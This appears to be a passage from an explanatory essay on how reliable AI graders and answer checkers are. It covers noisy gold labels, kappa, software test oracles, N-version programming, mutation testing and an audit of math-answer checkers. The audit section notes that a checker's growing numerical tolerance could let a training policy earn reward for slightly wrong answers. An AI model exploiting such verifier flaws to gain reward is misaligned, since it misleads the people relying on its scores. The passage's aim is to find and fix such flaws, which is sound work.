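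HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, compares its grader with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion, covering 29,511 cases. Most cases have only two judgements, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The dataset keeps these disagreements instead of settling them. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and macro F1 averages it over "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by passing everything. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

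### Comparing a test set with a certificate

RubricEval's check on its own labels is the closest these test sets come to a certificate's stated uncertainty. Two people judged a random sample of 160 items and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched the gold labels 85.0% of the time, though with a sample of that size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 79% and 91%. Pan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the labels are trustworthy. It also limits the scores, because if the people were right, a perfect grader would match only about 85% of the labels. The scores of 84.8% and 83.0% on the hard set are already near that level, so a difference between graders there may show only which of them shares more of the labels' mistakes.

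The homogeneity test for a reference material ensures that one vial can represent the batch. Test items are all different, so no item can represent another, and a developer can at most expect a score on part of the set to predict the score on the rest. The same model's domain scores in RewardBench 2 range from 66.3 to 98.4, so a score in one domain does not predict the score in another. Scores on small parts of a set are also imprecise. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) improved graders' instructions using 100 items from each of five domains and tested them on the remaining items. This followed the rule against checking a method on its calibration material, but left only 60 test items in the precise-instructions domain. If a grader gets about two thirds of 60 items right, its score is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, before any allowance for wrong labels.

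Agreement between labelling methods is good evidence only if the methods have different weaknesses, as NIST's certification modes require. RewardBench 2 comes closest to meeting this condition in the domain of precise instructions, where a program tests the constraint and a person reads the response for other faults. Its factual labels are weaker because both judges are language models, which may have learned the same misconception. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

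Shared mistakes are especially a problem for RubricEval's easy set. Pan and colleagues compared unanimous verdicts from their four models with human labels and found that 96.6% were correct. In the remaining 3.4%, all four models made the same mistake. When this happens during labelling, the mistake becomes a gold label, and a grader that judges the item correctly is marked wrong.

Unlike a vitamin in serum, which degrades, a test set can lose its value without changing. If its items get into a model's training data, the model may recall the labels instead of working them out, a problem known as contamination. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty common benchmarks and found no overlap, but publication exposes any test set to later training. They also found that scores on the first RewardBench and the new version matched less closely for outside models than for models they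 had trained themselves, a sign that developers had already tuned reward models to the first version. JudgeBench draws partly on LiveBench, which publishes new questions every month to limit contamination. JudgeBench's own 350 pairs date from 2024, though its makers designed the procedure so that anyone can apply it to new questions. The rise to 96.4% probably reflects better models, but the score alone cannot rule out that some had seen the questions.

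Labelled test sets usually leave out some kinds of output that a grader in use still has to judge. RewardBench 2 omits factual responses on which its two judges disagreed, and RubricEval omits criteria that its last two judges could not settle. VerifyBench excludes proofs and open-ended questions, and JudgeBench has no questions that GPT-4o always got wrong. Most of these exclusions make the gold labels more reliable. The sets also contain few responses designed to fool a grader, like the fake explanations that Huang and colleagues used. RubricEval deliberately uses unaltered responses from ordinary models in order to capture realistic failures.

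### When the reference is wrong

A few wrong labels can dominate the results of a good verifier. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict at a rate *v*, the gold labels are wrong at a rate *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent. For yes-or-no verdicts,

observed disagreement = *v*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *v*).

If the verifier is wrong on 2% of items and the labels are independently wrong on 5%, they disagree on 6.8%. Label errors cause nearly three quarters of these disagreements, and the verifier's apparent error rate is more than three times its true rate. If the verifier tends to be wrong on the same items as the labels, they disagree less often and the verifier may look better than it is.

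Some well-known test sets have error rates above 5%. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions labelled step by step. In a sample of tasks that require turning questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. An incomplete answer key can also introduce errors into data built with it. Researchers who needed wrong answers for an experiment collected a model's answers that had failed the check against the key, but on inspection 16.4% of them were correct.

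Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found a similar problem in MT-Bench, a popular set of chat questions. Its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came with reference answers by GPT-4, and 15 of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. The researchers rewrote those 15 by hand, then used the corrected set in an experiment on how reference answers affect a grader.

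### Graders and questions they cannot answer

The experiment needed questions with definite answers that experts could check. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions in business and finance with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. Six language models answered these and the 40 corrected MT-Bench questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure, counting any response with an error as incorrect. The same professionals annotated the responses to the finance questions. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

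Five of the six models then graded the responses, including their own. Each graded in three ways, with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. Because every grader had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the experts, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

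| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five graders did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. Giving them their own answers as references barely helped, since those answers were wrong. With an expert's answer, agreement rose sharply for every grader, and the small Qwen model graded more accurately than GPT-4o did without a reference.

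With an expert reference, three of the five graders did at least as well on the questions they had got wrong as on those they had got right. If the questions a model gets wrong were simply harder to mark, a large gap between the two groups would have remained.

An expert's answer is useful as a reference mostly because it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and compared several kinds of reference across all the graders. Kappa was 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed as correct, a difference within the uncertainty. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an answer to a different question. Kappa was lowest, at 0.21, with a reference that a person had edited to make it subtly wrong, because graders rejected correct responses that did not match it.

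The experts who judged the responses also saw the reference solutions, so their agreement with a grader given the same solutions may partly reflect the shared source. The quality control on the solutions makes this unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the experiment cannot measure how much it explains. The graders are also old by 2026 standards. Newer models can answer more questions, so they should need references less often. When they do need one, the question is more likely to be difficult for experts too, and a reliable reference will be harder to get.

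### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can flatter a grader that passes almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own proportion of verdicts but distributed them at random. Suppose experts and a grader judge the same 100 responses.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
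|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Experts reject | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the reference labels agree on 82 of the 100 responses, so p_o is 0.82. By chance, they would agree on a correct verdict for 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the responses and on a wrong verdict for 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so p_e is 0.74. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The 82% agreement does not show that the grader accepts 14 of the 20 wrong responses.

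The same correction lowers the measured agreement between physicians in HealthBench. Two physicians agree on roughly 78% of cases, but they would agree on about 65% by chance because 77% of all their verdicts are "met". That gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Norman and colleagues applied this correction in a study of 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026. They tested the graders on JudgeBench, the original RewardBench and 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and collected about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs. Some runs compared the graders' judgements with the gold labels. Others repeated the same judgements three to five times to measure consistency, or swapped the order of the responses to measure position bias.

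| Grader | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw agreement | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their figures do not support this. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible labels (a win for either response, or a tie). At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, well above the 0.51 they report.

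The rest of the gap probably arises because the two measures treat ties differently. The raw figures leave out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to use all the labels. Suppose 20% of the human labels are ties and a grader never calls one. Even if it agrees with people on 84.9% of the other comparisons, missing the ties lowers its agreement over the whole set to 68% and its kappa to 0.47.

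The JudgeBench columns are also odd, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher raw agreement but Claude Opus 4.6 has the higher kappa. Two graders this accurate could hardly produce that result if both measures covered the same items. The general warning about raw agreement is sound, but the size of the gap between raw agreement and kappa in this study doesn't show how much of the agreement was due to chance.

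Kappa depends on the mix of labels in the test set as well as on the grader. In the original RewardBench data, the better response is always in first position, so every gold label is "first". A grader that picks the first response 95% of the time is right 95% of the time, but its expected chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Even a more skilled grader could not score higher. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this, and kappa then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. J does not depend on the mix of labels, because it uses only the two error rates.

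The repeated runs showed that a grader can be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so neither position should have had an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. No grader had more than a negligible preference for longer responses, though the study used only one set of instructions. Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning of seven models to keep the comparison even, so those models may do better in ordinary use.

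Graders' rankings changed a great deal between test sets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that all 21 graders had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference could move a grader several places. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The labels also differ in kind, since MT-Bench records which response people preferred and JudgeBench records which one was correct. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing every grader on at least one set of each kind.

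### Whether quality can be a measurand

Correctness on a mathematics question is a reasonably well-defined measurand, but the quality of an essay or of medical advice may not be. If people mean different things by "quality", no gold label for it can be right. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science, where researchers must define a concept before they can measure it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a related argument by Aroyo and Welty, who reject the assumption that every item has a single true label. On that view, disagreement over a label can come from the content, the guidelines or the annotators, and is not always a mistake.

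HealthBench is a good test of the objection because its judges are qualified and its criteria are specific. Differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so a statistical adjustment for how strict each physician is would remove little of it. Differences between criteria explain another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to the case, but their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses. Their attempts to predict which cases would divide physicians support the objection better, because medical specialty, the length of the response and the wording of the criterion were all of little use.

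But the same study also found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high in cases with missing context or an ambiguous question as in cases with no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from poorly specified cases, which the makers of a test set can repair. However, this effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so repairing every such case would leave most of the disagreement.

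One reply to the objection is to define the measurand by a procedure, as metallurgists do with Rockwell hardness. The correct verdict on a medical response could be whatever a majority of qualified physicians would decide when applying a stated criterion under stated instructions. Each gold label then has a definite meaning, and its uncertainty comes from sampling physicians. Suppose 70% of all qualified physicians would accept a response. Two physicians drawn at random would both accept it 49% of the time, both reject it 9% and disagree 42%. Under this definition, a split between two physicians means that two are too few to determine the label, and is no evidence that the measurand is unstable.

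The procedure has to be reproducible, and rubrics are harder to reproduce than hardness tests. A panel trained differently or in another country might reach a different majority label, so the definition has to name the population of judges as well as the rubric. Majority labels also don't record how divided the panel was. A response that 51% of physicians would accept gets the same label as one that all of them would accept, although rejecting the first is a much less serious mistake for a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Basile and colleagues, who want evaluations to represent such disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

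Defining the measurand this way also means that we can no longer claim to measure quality in general, and that scores under different rubrics are not comparable. Perfect agreement with the panel shows only that a grader applies the rubric as the panel does. If the rubric rewards reassuring language that doesn't help patients, the panel and the grader will both reward it, and comparing the grader's verdicts with the gold labels will reveal no error. The procedure must also exclude the grader under test, because if GPT-4.1's own verdicts were correct by definition, the test could not find any errors in them.

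## The test-oracle problem in software and the ways round it

A gold label requires somebody who knows the right verdict. Software testers often have no such person, because many programs calculate things that no one has calculated before. In 1978 William Howden called the source of the right answer a "test oracle". Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982) describes programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle would take too much work to use.

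Suppose an engineer writes a program to calculate how far a planned bridge will sag under a full load of traffic. The engineer needs the program because the answer is unknown, so there is nothing to check the result against. The engineer can try the program on a plain beam, for which textbooks give a formula, but that test may never run the code that deals with joints and uneven loads. Weyuker described the same problem in programs that produce more output than anyone can check, and warned that a tester may feel sure of the right answer and be mistaken.

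### Four kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, though it may give no verdict on some inputs. The paper compares test oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it has no false positives, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so it has no false negatives. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

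Barr and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups. The last group covers ways of coping when the only oracle is a person.

| Oracle | Source of the verdict | Example of an error it misses | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal description of correct behaviour | A requirement that the description leaves out | 317 |
| Derived | Other evidence about the program, such as its documentation or an earlier version | A bug that the earlier version already had | 245 |
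| Implicit | Behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash | A wrong answer with no crash | 76 |
| Human | A person's judgement | A misunderstanding that the person shares with the programmer | 56 |

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner treats all oracles as rules of thumb that are useful but sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision. A tester who has to rely on a substitute for the right answer therefore needs to know which errors it can reveal.

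### Metamorphic testing

T. Y. Chen proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. The tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks a metamorphic relation, which must hold between the outputs. The tester can do this without knowing what any individual output should be.

Suppose a tester is checking a program that calculates sines to 100 digits. The tester doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to that precision, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. So the tester runs the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.908) and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the program has a fault, but the tester can't tell from the comparison which result is wrong or whether both are.

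A faulty program can still satisfy the relation sin(π − x) = sin x. For example, a program might compute 4x(π − x)/π², a parabola with roughly the same shape as the sine curve. Substituting π − x for x only swaps two factors, so the program satisfies the relation for every input. But for 1.234 it returns 0.954, while the true sine is 0.944.

Checking more relations catches more faults. The relation sin(−x) = −sin x exposes the parabola, which gives −2.19 for −1.234 instead of the −0.954 needed to match its earlier answer. The relation sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 exposes a program that returns twice the right value, a fault the other two relations would miss. But a program that triples its input by mistake satisfies all three relations, even though it returns sin 3x, which is −0.53 when x is 1.234.

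The method also works for programs that don't do mathematics. If a search for hotels in Sydney returns 1,671 results, nobody can easily tell whether the list is complete. Adding a price limit should return a subset of those results, so any hotel that wasn't in the first list is a sign of a bug. A website that leaves out a whole suburb would still pass this test, because the suburb would be missing from both lists.

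Testers can also choose a relation that is wrong. Doubling the load on the bridge should double the sag, but only while the steel stretches in proportion to the force on it. Beyond that point a correct program would violate the relation, and the tester would look for a bug that did not exist.

### Differential testing

Another way to test a program without knowing the right answer is to write it twice. Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. If the two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong, and with three or more programs a majority vote suggests which one. This method, called differential testing, suits compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, because popular languages have several compilers written by different teams.

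*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Several compilers translate the same program, and all the translations should print the same result when run. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. An implicit oracle is enough to catch a crash, but catching a silent mistranslation requires something to compare it with.

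The programs that expose these bugs can be very short. One in the team's poster *Finding Compiler Bugs with Random Testing* stores 1 in a memory cell, overwrites it with 0, copies the cell onto itself and prints it. The correct output is 0, but the program printed 1 when compiled with GCC, which is widely used.

Differential testing can also raise false alarms. For example, the C standard does not define what happens when a program reads past the end of an array, so two correct compilers may treat such a program differently. The team had to design its generators to avoid programs of this kind.

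The researchers also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved mathematically that its central stages translate correctly. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' paper as saying that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

The count of 325 leaves out any error that all the compilers made in the same way, because their outputs would have agreed. The number of such errors depends on whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

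### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to build very reliable systems on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and fail independently, they will fail together only once in a million runs. Some advocates also wanted to use this assumption to reduce the work of testing. They would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and treat every agreement as correct, with no other oracle.

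In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. They received 15 sets of inputs with correct outputs for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. These tests were different for each program, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

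Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program, called the gold program, which came from an earlier study and had already run on several million test cases. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

Six of the versions never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs.

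| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The excess is far too large to be chance. The test statistic was 100.5, and if failures were independent it would exceed 2.33 only once in a hundred experiments. The assumption of independence would fail even if the gold program had a bug, because on every input at least 19 versions agreed with that program and would have shared its error.

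Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. They do if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed. If the two versions had failed independently at those rates, they would have failed on the same input only about once in a hundred experiments of this size.

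Using versions from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both. One Virginia version and one Irvine version failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch one-off slips but miss shared misconceptions. In that case, the better tested two programs are, the more likely any remaining error is to be common to both.

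Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from about 700 per million inputs for a single version to about 40 for a majority vote among three versions. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The dispute over the result

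The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that students had written the versions casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the acceptance test only checked that a version was fit for the experiment. The versions in their experiment also failed on only 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in Kelly's own experiment, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen unusually hard inputs. A better process might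 reduce shared failures, but nobody had run a controlled experiment to test this.

Avizienis and Lyu also cited a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because in their own experiment many faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so their study could not contradict the earlier result.

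The critics thought the anti-missile problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson thought the longer specification allowed less diversity, because it specified which algorithms the programmers had to use.

Joseph objected that simultaneous failures are dangerous only if the versions produce the same wrong output. This is a reasonable point about testing, because a tester who compares two versions will notice if they give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed. They then repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 outputs and got identical results. Each output is a yes or a no, so two versions that get the same output wrong must give the same answer. The results therefore suggest that versions that failed together were usually wrong about the same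 output.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a replication led by David Eckhardt of NASA, supported Knight and Leveson. It used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. Eckhardt's team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. These experiments all used small programs written by students, so they do not show how strongly failures coincide in large commercial systems. Knight and Leveson claimed only that reliability estimates that assume independence may be much too optimistic.

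For the most critical systems, US aviation authorities accept roughly one failure in a billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish such a low rate, or justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at that level.

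N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, mainly because of cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. This makes voting among many versions affordable, but it does not make their mistakes independent.

### Mutation testing

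A test suite is a verifier too, and mutation testing measures how well it detects faults by planting them on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. Testers call these copies mutants and say that a test "kills" a mutant if it fails on it. Then

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

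where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original program.

*Lecture 2* of a software-engineering course gives the example of a program, min(a, b), that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns a if a < b and b otherwise. The table shows what three mutants do on two tests.

| Mutant | Test that min(1, 2) is 1 | Test that min(2, 1) is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a > b instead of a < b | Returns 2: killed | Returns 2: killed |
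| Always returns b | Returns 2: killed | Returns 1: survives |
| Checks a ≤ b instead of a < b | Returns 1: survives | Returns 1: survives |

The mutant in the last row chooses differently from the original only when a and b are equal, so the two programs always return the same value. No test can kill this mutant, so it does not count towards the score. The test of min(1, 2) therefore scores 100% on its own, and the test of min(2, 1) scores 50%.

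Equivalent mutants are hard to identify in a large program. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs always behave alike, so people have to inspect many of the surviving mutants. Suppose a test suite kills 80 of 100 mutants. Its score is 80% if none of the 20 surviving mutants is equivalent to the original program, and 91% if 12 of them are.

To kill a mutant, a test has to run the changed code, the change has to affect the program's internal state, and that effect has to reach an output that the test checks. This standard is stricter than code coverage, which is the share of the program's code that the tests run. A test that calls min(1, 2) and ignores the result adds to coverage but kills none of the mutants above.

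Real bugs often involve several lines of code, so a test suite that catches one-symbol changes will not necessarily catch them. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward, who introduced mutation testing in a 1978 paper, assumed that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right. They also assumed that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will detect most complex ones, which is known as the coupling hypothesis.

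*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared how well test suites detected mutants with how well the same suites detected 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs. It found a statistically significant correlation, even after allowing for the amount of code each suite ran, which tends to improve detection of both. For 73% of the faults, tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. Some of the remaining faults had no counterpart among the mutants because fixing them had required a different algorithm, and changing one symbol at a time does not imitate that kind of mistake.

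A mutation score also depends on the tool that plants the faults, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which tool was used. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* compares three tools on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. Mutants from IBIR led to the discovery of about 90% of the bugs, compared with 74% for μBERT and 73% for PIT. IBIR also produced about twice as many mutants as PIT and six times as many as μBERT, which may account for some of its lead.

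Both studies could use only faults that somebody had already discovered. Faults that have escaped every test so far may resemble mutants less closely.

Mutation testing also uses the original program as its standard. Suppose a programmer writes min so that it returns the larger number, then creates the tests by running the program and recording its outputs. Those tests could kill every non-equivalent mutant and score 100%, even though every expected result for two different numbers is wrong. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program, so the tester still needs an oracle to check whether the original program is correct.

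## Auditing verifiers with cases whose verdict is known by construction

An answer checker has a simpler job than most programs, because it only decides whether an answer matches the key. This lets a tester build cases with a built-in oracle, meaning that the correct verdict follows from how each case was made and nobody has to judge it. The tester takes an answer that matches the key and rewrites it in a way that cannot change its meaning. If the checker rejects the new version, that is a proven false negative. If the tester instead changes the meaning and the checker accepts the result, that is a proven false positive.

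If the answer key is 1/2, the checker should accept 2/4 and 0.5 and reject 1/3. These verdicts hold even if the key is wrong, because the checker is meant to compare answers with the key. If the true answer to the question is 3/4, for example, a checker given 1/2 as its key should still accept 0.5. The test therefore works even when the key is wrong, but it cannot detect the error.

This method applies metamorphic testing to a verifier. Because the tester knows the correct verdict for each case, a failure identifies a specific wrong verdict, whereas a violation of an ordinary metamorphic relation doesn't show which output is wrong.

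Chemists can prepare a reference sample in a similar way. A chemist who weighs 5 mg of a pure vitamin into 1 kg of solvent knows without a vitamin assay that the concentration is about 5 mg/kg. That value depends on the balance and the purity of the vitamin, just as a constructed test case depends on the rule the tester used to rewrite the answer. Commutability is a problem for both, because a constructed answer may not resemble the answers that models write, and a clean solution may not behave like a patient's serum.

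### An audit of four answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits answer checkers in this way. It is a single-author preprint from September, with published code and data. The audit starts from 4,990 answers, of which 2,990 come from existing mathematics datasets and 2,000 are synthetic, because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in the datasets. Xin applied 43 transformations in 14 categories to these answers and gave the resulting pairs to four checkers, which produced 307,420 verdicts.

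Two of the checkers are configurations of math-verify, a popular open-source library. One reads answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. The third is a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies both answers and compares them as text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

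A checker can reject an equivalent answer without being faulty. A text normaliser, for example, may never have been meant to extract an answer from a sentence. Xin therefore drew up a contract matrix, a table of the categories each checker is meant to handle, and scored each checker only on those. Xin reports some transformations separately, such as putting the answer in a box or adding a unit, and counts none of the results as errors because they depend so much on the checker's purpose. For example, acceptance of answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across checkers.

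The contract matrix makes the scores fairer but harder to compare. Xin reports that acceptance of equivalent answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% "on identical inputs", although two checkers were exempt from part of the test. The last column of the table restores the exempted categories, using Xin's published counts.

| Checker | Equivalent answers in its contract | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
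|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

On the full set, the text normaliser loses its lead because it rejected every answer that was a set or an unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 where the key had 1/3. The top two checkers also change places when Xin leaves out the synthetic answers, and the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%. The gap between the two math-verify configurations remains large however the results are counted. They disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so reporting a benchmark score with the library's name but not its settings leaves out something important.

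Most of math-verify's failures had little to do with mathematics. It accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. In the LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. This was partly because half of the equivalent answers in the audit belonged to this category, but the configuration also rejected these variants far more often, at 37.2% compared with about 2.8% for all the others. A trailing full stop is easy to strip, although earlier reports had blamed such failures on LaTeX parsing, which suggests a harder problem.

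### Rejecting and crashing

A checker can also return no verdict because it cannot parse the answer, crashes or runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0%.

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent answers and accepted all of those, so all its misses were crashes or parsing failures. Just over half of these involved unreduced fractions. The text normaliser always returned a verdict, and its errors were all wrong rejections. If the training code gives no reward in either case, both faults penalise the policy equally for a correct answer. The developer still needs to distinguish them, because crashes and parsing failures call for a better parser, while wrong rejections call for a better comparison.

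### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The audit also included wrong answers, among them the key plus or minus one. Three of the checkers rejected all of these. The cascade accepted some, because its numerical comparison uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It accepts an answer *a* for a key *k* if

|*a* − *k*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*k*|.

A tolerance is useful because it lets the checker accept rounded decimals, such as 0.33333 for 1/3, but the permitted error grows with the key. The checker rejects 10,000 when the key is 9,999, because the permitted error is 0.9999, but it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, because the permitted error is then exactly 1. When the key is 2,500,000, the checker accepts an answer that is off by 250.

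Xin's results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It rejected all 1,081 whose keys were below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose keys were 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of large keys in the test set. A tester using only keys below 10,000 would have measured 0% and missed the fault.

A policy could gain only a limited amount from this systematic error, because its answer would have to be within 0.01% of the right one. The fault matters most in counting problems with large answers, where being off by one is a natural mistake. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the fault. Xin does not name a training project that uses this cascade, so the audit does not show how often the fault has affected real training.

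### Fuzzing verifiers before training

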